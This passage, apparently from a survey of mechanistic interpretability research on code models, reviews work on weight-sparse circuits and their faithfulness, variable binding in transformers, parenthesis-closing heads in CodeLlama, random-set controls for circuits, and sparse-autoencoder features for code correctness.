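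Drori trained two-layer models on simple English stories and pruned them on three tasks. The first was choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, as in "when mia was at the park, she". The second was a version of the indirect object task with "him" or "her" as the answer, and the third was ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

OpenAI's main result mostly replicated. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes rather than edges, so the smaller circuits aren't entirely due to sparse models having fewer edges between the same number of nodes. The circuits also looked interpretable.

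The criticism rests on four kinds of evidence that the same circuits misdescribe the model.

- **A nonsense task.** Drori changed the right answers so that a male name called for "is" and a female name for "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, although the model had no reason to have learned this rule. The sensible version needed about 10 nodes.
- **Missing attention.** In the full model, one head attended strongly from the last token to the name. In the pruned circuit, it attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because pruning had kept only value channels that were active on names, so averaging over the whole prompt picked up little else.
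- **Changed roles.** One node was negative for female names in the pruned model and positive for male names in the original. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.
- **Different generalisation.** The pruning prompts for the indirect object task always contained one male and one female name, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". A circuit can match the first name's gender or choose the opposite of the second's. If both names are male, these rules disagree. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such prompts, so it can't have been relying on the opposite of the second name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts and kept the 77 circuits that reached the target loss. Many of them gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched.

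The short docstring prompts were similarly ambiguous, but the model does use more than one rule on them. Here, the pruning program often selected a rule that contradicts the model's behaviour.

Part of the explanation may be layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Suppose the full stream has size 10 and contains a signal of 1 for the right answer. Pruning halves the signal to 0.5 but shrinks the stream to 2. After division, the signal is 0.25 instead of 0.1, so it has a larger effect than before pruning. When Drori made the pruned model divide by the full model's values, much larger circuits were needed to reach the same loss. The change made circuits generalise better in one sparse model and worse in another.

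Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is at fault and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. Drori's tests also differ from OpenAI's in how they treat removed nodes, which probably matters. Drori set these nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later wrote that setting them to their mean activations might have been more faithful, but that matching a pronoun would then take about 100 nodes.

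The criticism therefore applies less to OpenAI's bracket circuit, which correctly predicted errors in the unpruned model, and to the quote circuit, whose output has a clear meaning in that model too. It applies more to the 16-fold reduction, which comes from the sizes of pruned circuits, because no one checked whether each node did the same job before and after pruning. The comparison may still hold because the sparse and dense models went through the same process, but Drori suggests repeating it with a pruning method that passes a test of faithfulness.

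### Choosing ablations that break the circuit

In the replies to Drori's post, one commenter was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, because they had generally found the opposite. Another described a similar problem in their own work and suggested that it occurs because a program that can remove any node can remove one side of a cancellation.

Suppose three nodes contribute +1, +3 and −3 to the right answer's logit difference, for a total of +1. A circuit containing only the +3 node scores higher than the full model, even though the −3 node normally cancels that node's contribution. The commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to restore in order to make the circuit fail. Here, restoring the −3 node would drop the score to zero. The adversary needs some limits, or it can also break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

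*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies this idea to a different kind of circuit, whose nodes are components of a model's weights. The researchers pruned graphs with and without an adversary, and concluded that the graphs found without one misrepresent the model's computation. Restoring randomly chosen components often seemed insufficient too, although the paper does not include those results. Nobody has reported running the adversarial test on OpenAI's Python circuits.

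Drori expected attribution graphs, another popular method, to be more faithful because their pruning doesn't directly optimise the final loss, but wanted someone to check this. Some of these graphs use cross-layer transcoders, which replace a model's MLP layers with more interpretable features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a toy model with a known mechanism. The transcoders could turn a multi-step computation into a sum of single-step computations with the same output. On the docstring task, this kind of error would hide the composition that makes the circuit worth studying.

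### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) extended this work in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* by studying single weights instead of task circuits. They removed single MLP weights from OpenAI's Python model and several other models, and looked for the tokens where the predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python functions to describe where these changes occurred. For one weight in the OpenAI model, the function checks whether the current token is `import` or `from`.

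To test a function, the researchers remove the weight everywhere and measure how much the loss rises, then restore the weight only where the function returns true. If removal raises the loss by 0.0010 and restoration reduces that increase to 0.0002, the function has recovered 80% of the effect. To pass, a function must recover at least 75% in this test and at most 25% when the weight is restored only where the function returns false. It must also return true at no more than half of all positions, which excludes functions that are true nearly everywhere.

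| Model | Training text | Weights that pass on one fresh sample | Weights that pass reliably over ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | Python | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | general text and code | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share an architecture and training text. The sparse model's rate is about six times the dense model's. OpenAI's model has no dense version in the table, so its higher figure could partly reflect how regular Python is. The rates changed by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

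This method removes one weight from an otherwise complete model, so it can't create a circuit by pruning away everything that interferes. Its results therefore support the claim that sparse training makes the model itself easier to interpret, even if Drori is right about pruning. However, the explanations describe when a weight matters, not what it computes, and they mostly refer to the current token or its neighbours. A rule such as "inside an open string" is hard to express this way, so some of the 85% of weights without a reliable explanation may have a simple role that the test can't capture.

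### Other routes to small circuits

It may also be possible to get small circuits without sparse weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. They let all the weights be nonzero but allowed only eight neurons in each MLP layer to be active at any token. For 15 further prompts, they looked for a set of neurons that preserved at least 95% of the model's probability for the next word when all other neurons were set to zero. For 14 of the prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough, and the median was 12.

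These circuits are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because each explains one prediction on one prompt, while the quote circuit has to work for a family of strings. These circuits were also found by zero-ablating neurons in search of a good score, so Drori's objections could apply to them.

Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also at ICML 2026, question whether special training is needed. They report that the MLP neurons of ordinary dense models give circuits as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite activations as a few learned features. However, their finding concerns MLP neurons, whereas attention channels find or count the relevant tokens in both the quote and bracket circuits.

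## Following a variable's type or value through code

The last of the three circuits that Gao and colleagues traced in their sparse Python models keeps track of a variable's type. This is easy to confuse with docstring completion, because in both cases the model uses a name that appeared earlier. Code can call for at least three kinds of lookup:

| Task | Earlier code | Prompt ends with | Right continuation |
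|---|---|---|---|
| Name the next argument | `size, shape` in a definition | `param`, after a docstring line about `size` | `shape` |
| Recall a variable's type | `current = set()` | `current` | `.add` |
| Find a variable's value | `m = 4`, then `p = m` | `#p:` (a query for `p`) | `4` |

In the docstring task, the answer is a name next to `size` in a list. In the type task, the answer might not appear in the earlier code, so the model needs to have learned that sets have an `.add` method. In the value task, the answer may be several assignments away from the name in the query.

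### Recalling a variable's type

A short snippet shows what the type circuit has to do:

```python
current = set()
for word in words:
    current
```

The next token should be `.add`. If the first line were `current = ""`, it should be `+=`, because Python code usually extends a string that way. The tokenizer treats `set()` and `""` as single tokens. According to Gao and colleagues, the model chooses between the continuations in two steps:

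1. In layer 4, head 73 acts at `set()`. It attends to recent tokens and copies the embedding of `current` onto `set()`.
2. In layer 6, head 26 acts at the last `current`. It uses that name as its query and the copied name at `set()` as its key. The two match, so the head attends to `set()` and copies the type information to the last token.

Write $e$ for the embedding of `current`, $t$ for the embedding of `set()`, and $M$ for the linear map that head 73 applies when it copies the name. Leaving out normalisation and everything else in the stream, the vector at `set()` is then $t + Me$. Head 26's attention score includes the term

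$$(W_Q e) \cdot (W_K M e),$$

while its value includes $W_V t$. The name therefore determines where the head reads, and the type determines what it copies.

The two heads use four query/key channels and three value channels. These channels have 100 edges to the rest of the network, compared with 41 for the main components of the quote circuit. Gao and colleagues call the computation only partially interpretable and describe their diagram as a rough schematic. They think the circuit may be hard to understand without the task prompts.

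They also traced it on a version of the task in which the variable is always called `current`. With a fixed name, head 26 doesn't have to compare names at all. It could use the same query every time and look for any token marked "just after `current`". If the prompt contains only one `set()` or `""`, the head could even look for that token directly. A second variable would make the test harder:

```python
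current = set()
title = ""
current
```

A head that matches names should still retrieve the set, while one that attends to the latest initial value would retrieve the string. This test is worth trying on the full model because *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* found that pruning can change how a head attends, although the type circuit at least keeps its query and key channels.

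Gao and colleagues also wrote a version in which the variable's name changes from one pair of prompts to the next but is the same within each pair, for example `count = set()` and `count = ""`. Activation patching between the two prompts would miss the step that copies the name, just as it missed head 0.2 in the docstring circuit. In early experiments, patching made it easier to get good scores, but the researchers found the resulting circuits unsatisfying. This is one reason they replaced removed nodes with averages over the pretraining data, which do not preserve the name in a particular prompt.

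### Finding the value at the end of a chain

Recalling a variable's type takes only one match, but its value may depend on a second variable, which depends on a third. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) studies how a transformer learns to follow such chains. The model has 37.8 million parameters and 12 layers, each with eight attention heads and an MLP.

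Wu and colleagues trained this model from scratch on 450,000 generated programs, with no ordinary Python or English. The study can show how a transformer might follow assignments, but not whether models trained on real code do it the same way.

Each program has 16 assignments and a query. The variables are single letters and the values are single digits. Here is a shortened invented example:

```
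k = 7
r = k
m = 4
p = m
s = p
t = p
#t:
```

The answer is 4. Finding it takes three steps, or hops, from `t` to `p`, from `p` to `m`, and from `m` to 4. The other lines are distractors. The chain from `r` to 7 is separate, while `s` branches off the correct chain at `p`.

Wu and colleagues found that models could solve simpler sets of programs without following the assignments, for instance by choosing the value at the end of the longest chain. To prevent this, they made their program generator extend existing chains with probability proportional to the cube of their length. For chains of lengths 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 1, 8 and 27, so the generator extends the longest 75% of the time. This produced several long chains in one program, often with shared parts. Wu and colleagues also balanced the dataset so that queries needing one, two, three and four hops were equally common.

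#### Three phases of training

Accuracy rose in two jumps, separated by a long plateau:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | predicts a digit, but not systematically the right one |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | rises quickly to 56% | favours the number on line 1, or on line 2 if there is one |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | rises from 56% to over 99.9% | finds the value wherever it is |

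The shortcut in the middle phase works because the first line has no earlier variable to refer to, so it always assigns a number. Long chains also tend to begin near the top of the program. During this phase, accuracy exceeded 90% when the answer was on line 1 and reached about 65% when it was on line 2. In the example above, the shortcut would give 7.

Six training runs with different random starts went through the same phases. In another run, Wu and colleagues left 10% of the variable-number combinations out of the training data, and the model learned about equally well. The model therefore can't have relied on memorised pairs such as `m` and 4.

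In *Syntax vs. Semantics*, Zhao and Du (2026) offer a possible reason for such delays. When a head gives a token very little attention, training barely changes that token's score, because the gradient for the score is proportional to the attention weight. If a useful token scores 5 below a token that dominates the head's attention, its weight is about $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, so the head is very slow to learn to attend to it.

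In small transformers trained on synthetic code, Zhao and Du saw attention start on tokens such as `=` and move to the variables at about the time accuracy rose. This observation fits their explanation but applies only loosely to the plateau at 56%, where the competing behaviour was a shortcut that often gave the right answer.

*Assign and Add* (2026) studied a small model that had to combine variable assignment with modular addition. The model learned addition first, reaching near-perfect accuracy on sums without variables while it was still learning to use assignments.

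#### Heads that carry the number

Wu and colleagues traced the mechanism by patching in activations from a program whose relevant chain started with a different number, such as `m = 9` instead of `m = 4` in the example. If the model then answered 9, the patched activation carried the number.

When the answer was not on one of the first two lines, the number generally moved along the chain. It started at the `4` in `m = 4`, moved to the `m` in `p = m`, and so on towards the query. Patching individual heads linked them to different parts of the route:

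| Movement | Main heads |
|---|---|
| First hop | 6.5 and, less strongly, 7.7 |
| Second and third hops | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| To the output position | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

Head 8.3 contributes to both the second and the third hop. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents the information similarly at each hop, instead of having a separate mechanism for each.

The route is less clear for four-hop programs, where the signal disappears after the second assignment in the chain. The model also remained accurate on chains of up to 13 hops when the answer was not near the top, although its training chains had at most four hops. The heads in layers 6 to 9 could not follow 13 hops if each layer completed only one.

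One possible explanation is that the model shortens chains by copying references before it copies the number. In the chain `u = t`, `t = p`, `p = m`, `m = 4`, one layer could copy the reference to `p` into the line for `u` and the number 4 into the line for `p`. The next layer could then copy 4 directly from the line for `p` to the line for `u`, skipping `t`. The distance covered could double at each layer, so four layers would be enough for 16 hops. This might also explain why the number seems to disappear partway along a four-hop chain. Wu and colleagues' patches couldn't detect the copied references, because changing the number leaves the variable names the same.

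Zhao and Du's theory makes a related prediction, that a head learns to attend to the next variable before it learns to fetch the final value. Testing either idea would require patches that change which variable a line refers to.

The accuracy on long chains may also be less impressive than it looks. If the test programs still had 16 assignments, a 13-hop chain would leave only three other lines, so there would be few wrong numbers to choose from.

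#### The old shortcut remains

After learning the general mechanism, the model still used a shortcut it had learned earlier. When the answer is on line 1 and the chain has at least two hops, the number usually goes straight to the colon at the end of the query in an early layer, without passing along the chain. Patching at the colon in layer 2 changed the answer in over 80% of programs with the answer on line 1, even late in training. The shortcut for answers on line 2 mattered only early in training. The model follows the chain mainly when the line 1 shortcut would give the wrong answer.

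Wu and colleagues tested the model on programs of 2 to 25 lines, although the training programs all had 16 assignments. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on line 2 or later. When it was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. These errors occur because the model uses a shortcut for answers on line 1, and the shortcut depends on the program having roughly the usual length.

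#### Names and numbers in the residual stream

Wu and colleagues next looked for the variable names and numbers in the residual stream at the token to the right of each equals sign. They reduced the stream there to 256 principal components, the directions in which it varies most. They then used simple classifiers to select 10 that identified the number and 26 that identified the variable on the left of the equals sign.

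Swapping only the number components between two programs produced the expected answer 92% of the time, and swapping only the name components did so 87% of the time. This is good evidence that the model uses the two kinds of information separately, as expected if it uses names to find a line and numbers to answer the query.

The model does not seem to keep a complete table of variables and values. Linear classifiers trained to read every variable's value from the newline token at the end of each line got at most 31% of the assigned values right and recovered the whole table less than 9% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model moves only the information it needs. However, patching located the useful information just before the newline tokens, so a classifier that read several positions together might do better.

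### How the three mechanisms match names

All three models appear to write a name onto a later token, where another head can use it to find that token:

| | Docstring circuit | Type circuit | Chained assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name written onto a later token | `size` onto `shape` | `current` onto `set()` | `p` onto the `m` in `p = m` |
| Source of the query | `size` in the docstring, fetched by head 1.4 | the current token | the variable in the query or on another line |
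| Information retrieved | the name `shape` | the variable's type | a number, perhaps by way of other references |

This is close to how an induction head works, but an ordinary induction head at the last `current` would attend to the equals sign after the first `current`. The type circuit attends one token further, to `set()`. The docstring circuit needs an extra step to fetch `size`, because its current token is `param`.

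The evidence for the shared pattern is uneven. In the docstring model, patching traced `size` from position to position. Gao and colleagues inferred the type circuit mainly by inspecting a pruned model. For chained assignments, the swaps show that the name on the left affects the answer through the token on the right, but Wu and colleagues don't identify the head that writes the name there.

The pattern also depends on word order. A head can write `current` onto `set()` because the name comes first. In `with open(path) as f`, the name comes last, so the causal mask prevents a head from writing `f` onto `open(path)`. The model could instead write information about the file onto `f` and retrieve it from there later.

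*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) reports a related problem in nine language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. After "Ann loves pie", a model can answer "What does Ann love?" by finding the item that has "Ann" attached to it, which the paper calls the lexical mechanism. It can't answer "Who loves pie?" this way, because "pie" comes after "Ann". For such questions, the models also use a "reflexive" mechanism, in which an earlier step retrieves a pointer to "Ann" and a later step uses it to find the name.

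The models also have a positional mechanism, which locates the answer by its place in the list, such as the second clause. In lists of 20 clauses, this worked well near the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of behaviour in the middle, where the models relied more on the other two mechanisms. An account combining all three had 95% agreement with the models' next-token probabilities. The docstring model's use of both matching and counting therefore looks less strange than it did in 2023, since matching resembles the lexical mechanism and counting resembles the positional one.

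### Whether the docstring circuit binds variables

Programmers say that an assignment binds a name to a value, so that a later use of the name retrieves the value. By this definition, retrieving 4 for `m` after `m = 4` involves binding. So does retrieving a variable's type, if the model does it by matching the name.

In the docstring case, by contrast, `shape` is related to `size` only because it follows `size` in the definition, not because it is its value. The circuit matches `size` by name and then copies the name that follows it. Heimersheim and Janiak's term, "docstring induction", describes this better than "variable binding". Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "binding" more broadly, for connecting related entities in a text, which could include what the docstring circuit does.

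*Case Study*, an unsigned web page that assesses the evidence for the docstring circuit, makes the stronger objection that the model might just copy the argument at the same position in the list, and that the tested prompts cannot rule this out. That is true of the short prompts. But in the longer prompts used for the tracing, the third docstring line calls for the fifth argument after `self`, so copying by position would give the wrong argument. The page is more convincing when it points out that nobody has tested whether the whole circuit also tracks names elsewhere, such as in function bodies or class attributes.

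Exchanging `size` and `shape` in the definition would also separate name matching from the answer's fixed position in the longer prompts:

```python
def f(self, files, obj, state, shape, size, option):
```

If the docstring still describes `state` and then `size`, the possible rules predict four different names:

| Rule | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Find `size` and copy the next argument | `option` |
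| Copy the third argument, for the third docstring line | `state` |
| Always copy the fifth argument | `size` |
| Copy the earliest argument not yet described | `files` |

The traced circuit should favour `option`, but that result would only confirm that the model finds a name and copies what is next to it. A prompt about default values would come closer to testing for binding. If the definition contained `size=3, shape=5` and the docstring line for `size` ended with "defaults to", the model would have to retrieve 3, the value assigned to `size`.

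## Applying the methods to larger code models

The docstring model has 32 attention heads, few enough to patch each one at every position. CodeLlama-7B, a code model that Meta released in 2023, has 1,024, and each of its 32 layers also has an MLP. The docstring model has 1,248 edges into its heads, while CodeLlama has about 1.5 million by the same count, not including the MLPs. Testing edges one at a time, as ACDC does, is hardly practical at that size.

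Researchers studying models with billions of parameters have kept the narrow task, the templated prompts and usually the logit difference, but they trace much less of the mechanism, often only its last step.

### Closing parentheses in CodeLlama

Miller, Rai and Yao (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, studied how CodeLlama-7B finishes lines like this one. (This is a different Miller from the one who tested the docstring circuit's faithfulness.)

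```python
#print a string 12
print(str(str(12
```

The right next token is `)))`, because the tokenizer has single tokens for runs of up to four closing parentheses. The comment shows that the number is complete, since the model could otherwise reasonably add another digit.

The 168 prompts call for two, three or four closing parentheses, and the model gets 100%, 76% and 100% of them right, respectively. Three closing parentheses aren't necessarily harder than four, because all the failures came from prompts with nine to eleven opening parentheses, and no prompt that needed four closing ones had more than eight.

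The researchers used the logit lens to see at which layer the correct token ranks first. This method multiplies an intermediate vector by the unembedding matrix, as if the model ended there. In the median prompt that needed `))`, this token ranked first from layer 25 onward. When the answer was `)))` or `))))`, it ranked first only in the final layers.

The same multiplication shows how much a single head's output adds directly to each logit. The score here was the right token's logit minus the logit of the token with one fewer parenthesis. Attention layers helped at least as much as MLPs, and a few heads supplied most of the attention layers' contribution. Head 30.0 favoured the right number of parentheses in all three groups of prompts. Head 27.24 always favoured `))`, so it helped when two parentheses were missing and hurt otherwise.

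Both heads attend mainly to the innermost function call that is still open, so their attention patterns reveal little about what each head does, as with head 0.5 in the docstring model. The patterns also don't show how head 30.0 gets the count. An earlier component may have written the count at that function name, much as head 1.4 writes `size` at a comma.

Miller and colleagues did not patch or ablate anything, so their evidence is about direct contributions to the output. In the docstring model, head 1.4 fetches `size` so that later heads can find `shape`. Their method would find the argument movers in that model but would probably miss head 1.4, and might even make it look harmful.

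### Amplifying the reliable heads

Much of the same team then added an intervention in *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, all released between 2019 and 2023. The prompts follow four fixed templates that need one to four closing parentheses. Within each template, the prompts differ only in a three-digit number.

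They scored each head by how often its direct contribution ranked the right token above the other three parenthesis tokens. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, 27 reached 70% accuracy on one template, six on two templates, and only head 30.0 on all four. Accuracy on one template means little, because a head that always ranks `))` highest scores 100% on one template and 0% on the others.

Head 30.0 scored nearly 100% on every template, while the full model averaged 96%. The comparison somewhat favors the head, which selects among only four tokens while the model selects from its whole vocabulary. Still, the model clearly contains the information needed for the right answer even when its output is wrong.

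MLP neurons are more limited. A neuron adds a fixed vector $v$ to the residual stream, multiplied by a coefficient $m$ that depends on the prompt. Its direct contribution to the logits is

$$m\,(v W_U),$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Changing the size of $m$ leaves the order of the tokens unchanged, and changing its sign reverses the order. One neuron in layer 19 favours `)` when $m$ is negative and both `)))` and `))))` when it is positive. Its coefficient averages −1.04 on prompts that need one parenthesis and 1.29 on those that need four. A single neuron can therefore put at most two of the four tokens first.

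The researchers call a component sound if it is accurate on more than one template, and argue that errors occur when many faulty components outweigh the sound ones. Suppose that a sound head adds 2.0 to the logit difference between `)))` and `))`, and everything else adds −2.5. The total is −0.5 and the model picks `))`. Multiplying the sound head's output by 1.5 gives

$$1.5 \times 2.0 - 2.5 = 0.5,$$

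so the model now picks `)))`.

RASTEER ranks attention heads first by how many templates they are accurate on, then by how reliably they promote the right token without promoting wrong ones. It multiplies the outputs of the top heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0 at every position, using the same heads for all four templates. The last column below gives the results with up to 60 heads amplified.

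| Model | Three parentheses, before | Four parentheses, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 49% | 0% | about 100% on three, little gain on four |
| GPT-2 medium | 93% | 0% | about 100% on both |
| GPT-2 large | 88% | 0% | about 100% on both |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | about 100% on both |
| Llama2-7B | 100% | 1% | about 100% on both |
| CodeLlama-7B | 98% | 87% | about 100% on both |
| Pythia-6.9B | 100% | 83% | about 100% on both |

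In GPT-2 XL, amplifying just five heads raised accuracy on three parentheses from 0% to 100%, while amplifying 60 MLP neurons had no effect. Amplifying 20 heads hardly reduced the larger models' general coding ability. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, CodeLlama solved one fewer than before, Pythia one more and Llama2 nine more.

These results show that the sound heads can produce the right answer when amplified, but not that faulty heads cause the errors, because amplifying a helpful head would work whatever was opposing it. Ablating the supposedly faulty heads would be a more direct test, like the removal of heads 0.0 and 2.2 from the docstring model. The test prompts also use the same templates as the prompts used to rank the heads, and Rai and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may exaggerate the benefit.

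#### Circuits found by patching

For comparison, the team also looked for circuits by activation patching. They kept every MLP, because searching over MLPs would have taken too much compute, and treated each attention head at each token position as a separate unit. They had first tried faster approximations such as edge attribution patching, but these produced no reasonably faithful circuits.

In CodeLlama, keeping 31, 23, 5 and 152 of these units was enough to recover at least 90% of the correct token's normalised logit on the four templates, respectively. In GPT-2 XL, the template with two parentheses required 8,179 units. Patching therefore still works on larger models, but the circuit it finds may be far too large to understand.

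Amplifying heads that matter to a circuit can reduce accuracy. Amplifying ten of RASTEER's heads in GPT-2 medium gave about 100% accuracy on four parentheses, but also amplifying five circuit heads from earlier token positions reduced it to 4%. Those five heads probably pass information to later heads, which may not work properly when that information is unusually strong.

In Pythia, two non-overlapping sets of four heads each raised accuracy to about 100%. This suggests that the heads are quite redundant, so a patching experiment that removes one head at a time could underestimate the importance of many heads.

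### Comparing a circuit with random sets

If we replace the activations of 40 of a model's components with those from another prompt, the output will probably change whichever 40 we choose. To show that a circuit is special, a researcher therefore has to compare it with random sets of the same number of components. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* made this kind of comparison for the docstring circuit.

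Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, reports that ablating five heads chosen by attention pattern in OLMo 1B lowered accuracy on sequences such as the days of the week by 81 percentage points. Ablating five random heads from the same layers lowered it by an average of 57.5 points over ten draws, with a standard deviation of 18.1. Most of the drop therefore came from disturbing those early layers, rather than from the particular heads chosen.

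Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, applied a random-set control to code models' preference for Python. They studied five base models with 1.3 to 14 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned version of each, with Rust, C# and PHP as the alternatives. A setting is one model paired with one target language, so the base models give 15. The search for a circuit has four steps:

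1. Mean-ablate each attention head and MLP on a prompt in the target language, and keep the $k$ components whose removal most weakens the model's preference for that language.
2. Patch their activations from the target-language prompt into a matching Python prompt.
3. Add components one at a time, strongest first, until they produce 90% of the effect of all $k$ together.
4. Compare the resulting circuit with 30 random sets of the same size.

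The last step uses a t-test with a correction for testing many settings. Without the correction, 15 tests at the 5% level would give 0.75 false positives on average if no circuit were special.

With $k = 12$, one of the 15 settings produced a circuit that beat the random sets and pushed the model towards the target language, compared with six settings at $k = 40$. A researcher who had tried only 12 components could easily have concluded that no small set of components is responsible for the preference.

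One possible reason for the difference is that the first step measures which components the model needs on one prompt, while the second measures which are enough to change its behaviour on another. The two sets can differ, as with noising and denoising in the docstring model, and a short list may leave out components that matter for patching.

The circuits also differ greatly in ways the count of six doesn't show. The last column below shows each circuit's effect divided by the full difference in score between the target-language and Python prompts.

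| Model | Target language | Components in the circuit | Shift in score | Share of the full difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | Rust | 1 | 0.066 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | C# | 39 | 0.612 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | C# | 2 | 0.023 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | PHP | 2 | 0.049 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | PHP | 4 | 1.250 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | C# | 1 | 0.018 | 1% |

Only the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B circuit is both small and strong. The 39-component circuit contains nearly all the candidates, so the search hardly narrowed them down. The other four circuits do better than random sets but barely affect the model's choice.

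The control could be stricter. The circuits consist mostly of MLPs, but CodeLlama has 32 heads for every MLP. If the random sets match a circuit only in size, about 97% of their members in CodeLlama will be attention heads, and an MLP may outperform them just because it has a larger output. Xu drew random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones, which avoids this problem.

### What the Python preference measures

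Kumar and colleagues score a prompt $x$ by adding up the probabilities of tokens that typically begin code in each language:

$$\Delta(x) = P_{\text{target}}(x) - P_{\text{Python}}(x),$$

where each $P$ is the total for one language. A score near 1 means that the model is about to write the target language, and a score near −1 means Python. Their 64 constructed pairs force a choice at a known position. The Python prompt looks like this, and the Rust version has Rust code and Rust tags:

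```python
# language: python
def add(a, b):
    return a + b
# language: python
```

The measured preference is the difference between the two scores. For CodeLlama and Rust, it is $0.818 - (-0.693) = 1.511$, and the average over the base models is about 1.6. On 128 pairs of naturally written functions, which covered only C# and PHP, the difference never exceeded 0.012.

Neither number is a good measure of how strongly a model prefers Python. A model with no preference that followed the language tags would score close to 2 on the constructed prompts. In the natural code, the researchers scored the position where each example happened to end. The model was seldom about to write an opening keyword in any language there, so even a model with a strong preference would score near zero.

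A third set of prompts, which ask for a function without naming a language, comes closer. Their average scores ranged from −0.39 to 0.08, with 12 of the 15 base settings leaning towards Python. So the default exists but is much weaker than 1.6 suggests. The circuits in the table are probably better described as helping the model follow a language tag.

Switching the model from Python to another language was also hard. Patching in a circuit moved the score on the Python prompt above zero in two of 45 settings. Steering, which adds the average difference between target-language and Python activations, changed the most likely next token to the target language in nine. Most of these needed a strength of at least 2, and the generated text often became repetitive at the higher strengths.

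### Whether the same components recur

A circuit found in one model would be more useful if researchers could look for it in the same place in other models. Xu tested this on the indirect object task in three models with about a billion active parameters. The most important heads were previous-token heads in Pythia 1B, heads that suppress the repeated name in OLMo 1B, and name movers in OLMoE. Pythia also has heads that attend to the right name as name movers do, but ablating them raised accuracy by 7 points. Researchers who search a larger model for argument movers by attention pattern could likewise pick heads that lower accuracy.

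In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, using a method developed on a sparse eight-layer Python model. For each construct, such as a `for` loop, the method finds the MLP neurons that are active in every prompt containing it. It then removes those that are also active when the word `for` appears in a string, comment or variable name.

The same constructs tended to have large shares of dedicated neurons in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the share peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and at layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek, so the peak layer in one model is a poor guide to the peak layer in another. The method also needed a stricter definition of "active" for these dense models, because almost every neuron passed a very low threshold.

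### From heads to learned features

Since a head or neuron can have several jobs, some researchers now work with learned features instead, such as those that sparse autoencoders produce.

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features related to correct code in Gemma-2-2B, which solved 29.9% of a set of basic Python problems. One feature predicted failures with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.821. However, predicting failure every time would score

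$$\frac{2 \times 0.701 \times 1}{0.701 + 1} \approx 0.824,$$

so the feature is no better than a constant guess by this measure.

Steering with another feature fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the right ones, or about 28 fixed and 44 broken per 1,000 problems. When the researchers edited the weights so that the model could no longer write this feature's direction, 83.6% of the correct programs failed, compared with 19.0% for a control feature. This is good causal evidence that the model needs the direction to write code, but weaker evidence that the direction represents correctness, because the edited model often wrote only comments or nothing.

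In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built an attribution graph for each line of code that Gemma-2-2B-IT wrote. An attribution graph estimates how learned features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. The team then trained a classifier on properties of the graphs, such as size and density, to tell correct lines from incorrect ones. In Python, the classifier's AUC was 0.80, compared with about 0.51 for methods based on the model's confidence.

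The labels make this result harder to interpret. They come from GPT-4o, which was told to mark the first line with a logical mistake, and every line after it, as wrong. Later lines are therefore more likely to be labeled wrong, and their graphs may well be larger because the prompt is longer. None of the eight comparison methods uses a line's position, so we can't tell how much of the AUC comes from position.

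The causal evidence in He and colleagues comes mainly from one binary search program, where setting a single feature to zero changed the faulty line `high = mid` to the correct `high = mid - 1`. The feature therefore affected that line, but without a success rate over many programs or a comparison with zeroing other features, this is weak evidence about errors in general.

### The docstring circuit in larger models

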